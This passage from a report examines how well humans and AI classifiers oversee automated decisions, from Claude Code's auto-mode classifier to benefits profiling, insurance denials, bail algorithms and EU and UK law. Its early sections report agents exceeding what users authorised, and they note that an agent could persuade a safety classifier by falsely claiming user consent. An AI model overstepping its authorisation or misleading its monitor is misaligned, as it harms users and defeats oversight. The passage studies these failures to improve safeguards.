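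Asking people fewer, better questions may be more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a coherent piece of work and then showing the user all the changes together. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked, but they revised the agents' plans beforehand and steered them away from likely problems. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment at that stage. But Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what will follow. An agent can depart from a plan its user has approved, so irreversible actions still need a separate check.

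### When another model gives the approval

Anthropic now has a second model do most of that checking. In auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, a classifier examines actions that could do real damage and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%).

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier also interrupts people much less. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

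An early version of Anthropic's classifier did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 collected cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But it is very probably an improvement for users who were already approving prompts without checking them.

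Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

With automatic approval, people still need to review the code later. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and their colleagues have to find time to read them.

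The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations because the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) provide evidence that AI reviewers are vulnerable to this kind of reassurance. They had eleven configurations of AI models audit real functions for security flaws, using notes from a program that analyses code. Some of the notes were false, claiming either that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

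False reassurance lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues behaved somewhat similarly, spending their time on the lines GPT-4 had criticised and neglecting the others.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The instruction that did best in Liu and Gao's first tests failed on new code. It worked better to have a model first check each of the tool's claims against the code, then show the auditor which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the tool gave false reassurance. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

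## Benefits, bail, credit and insurance: override records and legal tests

A developer who approves an agent's bad command usually damages their own project, but when a job-centre clerk or an insurance doctor approves a computer's recommendation against someone, that person can lose money, treatment or liberty, and may go to court over who made the decision. Researchers and journalists have therefore looked closely at how often officials in these fields change what their tools recommend. Some of the tools are simple scoring formulas rather than AI, but the people reviewing the results face the same choice of whether to confirm or change them.

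### Unemployment profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program scored 24 pieces of information about each person from 0 to 8 points each. Eight of these pieces, such as age, came from the person's registration, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. People in profile III could get very little help. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that a third of Poland's unemployed were in this group.

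Clerks made the final decision, but they had to give a reason only if they changed a profile. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. Other accounts give an early figure of under 1%.

The program's accuracy doesn't explain why clerks made so few changes. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the program used unreliable data, misapplied a psychological measurement model and used a formula fitted to its designers' prior assumptions. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, partly to divide up a limited budget. Nobody could calculate the program's accuracy, because a person had no "true" profile to compare with the program's answer.

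Clerks didn't trust it much either. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), blames heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

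The override rate also missed some decisions that clerks made. HIIG describes some clerks who treated the computer's answer as final and others who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, which they could do by choosing different interview answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 preset answers, so a clerk could pick one that led to a more useful profile and would then have nothing to override.

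Suppose clerks openly change three profiles in a hundred and steer the results of another twelve through the interview answers. The override rate is 3%, but the clerks have determined 15% of the results. This hidden influence could help somebody whose circumstances don't fit the form, but it could also favour people the clerk likes. Neither the claimant nor a manager would find a written reason for it.

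*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how clerks supervised it. Researchers who looked only for automation bias would have missed most of these. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had specified the personal data the system used in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks or the computer had made the decisions.

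### Signing denials at Cigna

The main evidence about review at the American health insurer Cigna was how little time doctors spent on each claim. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) described a system called PxDx that compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two weren't on Cigna's list of accepted matches, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed it. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

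That is about 100 hours of work for all 300,000, whereas one minute on each patient's file would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a file.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. But a patient who has already had the test may have to pay for it if the claim is denied.

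The speed would be easier to defend if the policy covered the procedure only for the listed diagnoses, since a doctor would then have nothing to judge. If coverage depends on whether the patient needed the procedure, the doctor may need the patient's file to decide. ProPublica's figures don't give an override rate, because they count the denials doctors signed and not any they refused to sign. A low appeal rate wouldn't show that the denials were right, either. In one internal estimate that ProPublica obtained, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

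Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let central claims under employee benefits law proceed. The patients' health plans assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, so one issue was whether a doctor who signs a computer's results in bulk has made such a decision. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

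Pressure to process many cases can have the same effect in government. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported income and sent debt notices. Many staff processed the notices without a proper review because their targets were based on the number they issued. They could in theory stop a wrong notice, but their managers wanted them to keep up the pace.

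### When child-welfare screeners caught a fault

Staff can respond to a tool's mistakes when conditions are better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be at risk. A program gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A very high score normally triggers an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to an exception.

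For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Screeners had changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

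The fault in effect seeded a large number of unplanned errors into real cases. Screeners had some means of noticing them, because they heard the caller's allegation and could look at the family's records themselves, whereas the doctors in the heart-sound experiment had little except the recording.

However, a "wrong" score in this study means one that differs from what the program would have given without the fault. The study shows that screeners noticed signs of faulty inputs, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated score misjudges a family. It also doesn't establish that their overrides improved decisions overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and screeners reject 35% of the wrong ones and 20% of the rest. They would be less likely to follow a wrong score, but they would reject about 18 wrong scores and 190 sound ones.

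### When judges overrode a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in American bail courts who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date. The judges often overrode it.

It is hard to tell whether they were right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them later miss court. To find out whether the algorithm would have done better, we need to know how many of the 70 defendants it rated safest would have missed court. This judge jailed some of those 70. But the court had assigned similar defendants more or less at random to other judges, who released some of them. The researchers used the behavior of those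 released defendants to estimate what the jailed ones would have done.

They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge didn't score badly just for being lenient. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override, like Reviewer B in the earlier example. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

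These judges had real authority over bail and used it. By most of the tests philosophers propose, the decisions were their own, yet most of their overrides made the results worse. An agency that judged its oversight by how often officials disagreed with the computer would have rated these courts highly and the Polish job centres poorly, without learning which officials were helping anyone.

A court that banned overrides would lose the good ones along with the bad. Angelova and colleagues find some signs that the better judges used relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less inclined to overreact to striking events. Courts could show each judge how their past overrides turned out, though they would need the study's statistical method to estimate the results for people in jail. The study measures only misconduct, so it would count a release as a mistake even if the judge accepted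 a slightly higher risk because the defendant would lose her job or home in detention.

### SCHUFA and the credit score that became a decision

The first test in European law is whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal usually has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

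Under EU guidelines, a lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the guidelines as stating that an organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". But it adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes the involvement meaningful.

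In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her loan application. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed only the general method and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

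The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank had a human decision-maker but couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duties under Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the test as whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to decide.

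By this test, it is not enough for a person to have the final say. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority. The Polish profiles would probably have counted as decisions, since clerks left more than 96% of them unchanged. But Article 22 didn't apply for most of the time the system was in use, because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018.

A regulator could measure whether a lender relies heavily on a score. Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants who score 601 and 15% of those who score 599, though the two groups have similar incomes and debts. A two-point difference can't predict much about who will repay, so the 65-percentage-point drop in approvals must come from how the lender uses the score. This measure is close to a flip rate but doesn't require randomization. If a lender relies heavily on a score without a fixed cut-off, approvals would fall gradually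 and the regulator would need a more elaborate comparison.

But strong dependence on the score doesn't show that nobody checked, since careful loan officers would usually agree with a very accurate score too. To find out whether anyone checked, the regulator would need cases in which the file contradicts the score, for example because the agency has attributed a stranger's debt to an applicant with the same name.

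The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance must be, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. Still, the ruling gives credit agencies a reason to care how lenders use their scores.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act's rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

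The Act is also more permissive than Article 22. It keeps a general ban on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, but otherwise allows significant automated decisions with safeguards. People must be told about such a decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

The safeguards apply only where nobody was meaningfully involved, so an organisation has an incentive to exaggerate what its reviewers do. A lender that openly automates its refusals has to explain them and hear objections. If it adds an employee who approves every refusal, it may claim that these duties don't apply. The applicant would then lose the right to a human review because a person had supposedly already done one.

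In a September 2026 report on regulating AI, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough, as quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

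The committee's standard is demanding, but the word "simply" allows for a reviewer who learns something from the output and still weighs the rest of the file. If any influence from the output disqualified a reviewer, almost no assisted decision would pass. In most of the experiments described earlier, seeing a model's answer changed people's views, including those of doctors and data analysts who took the task seriously. An organisation could provide evidence that its reviewers weigh the rest of the file by having some of them decide before seeing the output.

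The report only makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law. Crick also points out that people can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know that AI influenced it. For example, someone whose loan application is rejected after a token review may never learn that it was scored.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a system and a customer puts it to use. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits and price health insurance. Under Article 14, the company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers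 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in its drafting history that explains why it names only this one. They fear that providers will try to meet the duty only by putting a warning in the manual. Such warnings had only a limited effect in the cockpit experiments.

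Laux and Ruschemeier think a warning that doesn't work shouldn't satisfy Article 14, because the article requires effective oversight. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the lender or benefits office decides how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to someone who overrides the AI too often. They therefore argue that Article 26 should make these organisations responsible for the causes of ineffective oversight that they control.

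Proving a violation would be difficult. A single mistaken approval isn't enough to show that automation bias caused the mistake, and repeating the decisions as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers or look for suspiciously short review times in the logs. Evidence like Cigna's 1.2-second review time would be useful in such a case.

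Courts may also disagree about what the right decision was. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a hiring system's provider treats a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This fails the provider's test, but an overseer might look at the candidates and find nothing wrong, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage. It would be hard to prove that the overseer deferred too much to the system when people disagree about whether the system made a mistake.

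A provider worried about automation bias could overcorrect by designing a screen that casts doubt on every output, which would lead reviewers to reject more good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may implicitly accept such errors to preserve human autonomy. The bail study suggests that these errors can cause serious harm, which falls on defendants and applicants rather than reviewers.

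Overseers may not protect people's rights even when they do exercise judgment. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Those who saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than those who saw recommendations from an AI that wasn't. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

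These duties will apply from December 2027 (McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*). The EU originally planned to apply them from August 2026. Until the duties take effect, Article 14 is a guide for designers, and refused applicants cannot enforce it.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system used in one of the high-risk fields from Article 14 if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a preparatory task" for an assessment that a person will make. The Act's explanatory text lists searching files, linking data and translating documents as examples. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so an AI system that produced a credit score like SCHUFA's would still be high-risk.

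Even seemingly harmless tasks such as translation and file handling can settle a case. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to summarise claimants' letters, and a summary omits a claimant's statement, in the last paragraph of the letter, that they can't stand for more than ten minutes. A clerk who reads only the summary will refuse the claim, reasoning soundly from incomplete evidence. The omission determines the outcome even though the system gave no verdict, much as it does when a search misses the water utility's notice.

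The exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies before selling the system, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority has to check this assessment first. They also worry about a related exemption for systems that look for patterns in earlier human decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper review. People may over-rely on a system whatever its makers intended. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers be required to consider automation bias before claiming an exemption.

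The SCHUFA test suits these cases better because it depends on how people use the output. An office could give clerks the full letter in a random sample of cases and the summary in the rest. If clerks grant noticeably more claims when they read the full letter, the summaries are influencing decisions and the task is not merely preparatory. The Act doesn't require this comparison.

### What a regulator could measure

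The rules differ in how much a regulator could verify with data.

| Rule | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The decision doesn't draw strongly on the automated result | Compare decisions on similar people with different scores |
| UK test | A person was meaningfully involved | See whether reviewers respond to contrary evidence, and how long they take |
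| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Inspect the design; plant errors to test effectiveness |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Mostly training records and job descriptions; workload data |
| AI Act, preparatory tasks | The system only prepares a human assessment | Read the provider's own assessment; compare decisions with and without the system |

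The first two rules concern what happened in actual decisions, so an organisation's records can be evidence for or against it. The AI Act's duties are largely about preparation, so a lender could complete all its training and still have reviewers who approve everything. The word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves room for a test of results, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions as defined in Article 22 of the GDPR.

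The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions behind much oversight. They include the beliefs that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it and that a person can make up for a bad system. It recommends "a presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so the organisation would have to supervise the tool as though it decided alone. The paper isn't a legal interpretation. Its approach would reverse the incentive in the British rules, since adding a reviewer who changes nothing would bring no advantage.

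It also recommends regular outside audits of how much staff depend on a system. One such audit found that in 95% of cases, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. By itself, that figure is as hard to interpret as the Polish one. The EDPS suggests that auditors also test whether officers decide better if they record their own view first.

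Airports already use seeded errors for this kind of check. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and security staff learn immediately whether they spotted each one. An insurer could do the same with invented claims whose files contain a clear medical reason to pay. This would be harder in a job centre, where the clerk meets the person, but an office could still test decisions made on paper.

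A refused applicant can't run any of these tests, because they have only one decision and it takes hundreds of decisions to show whether reviewers respond to evidence. The lender, insurer or benefits office has the records, but none of these laws requires it to publish an override rate or measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.
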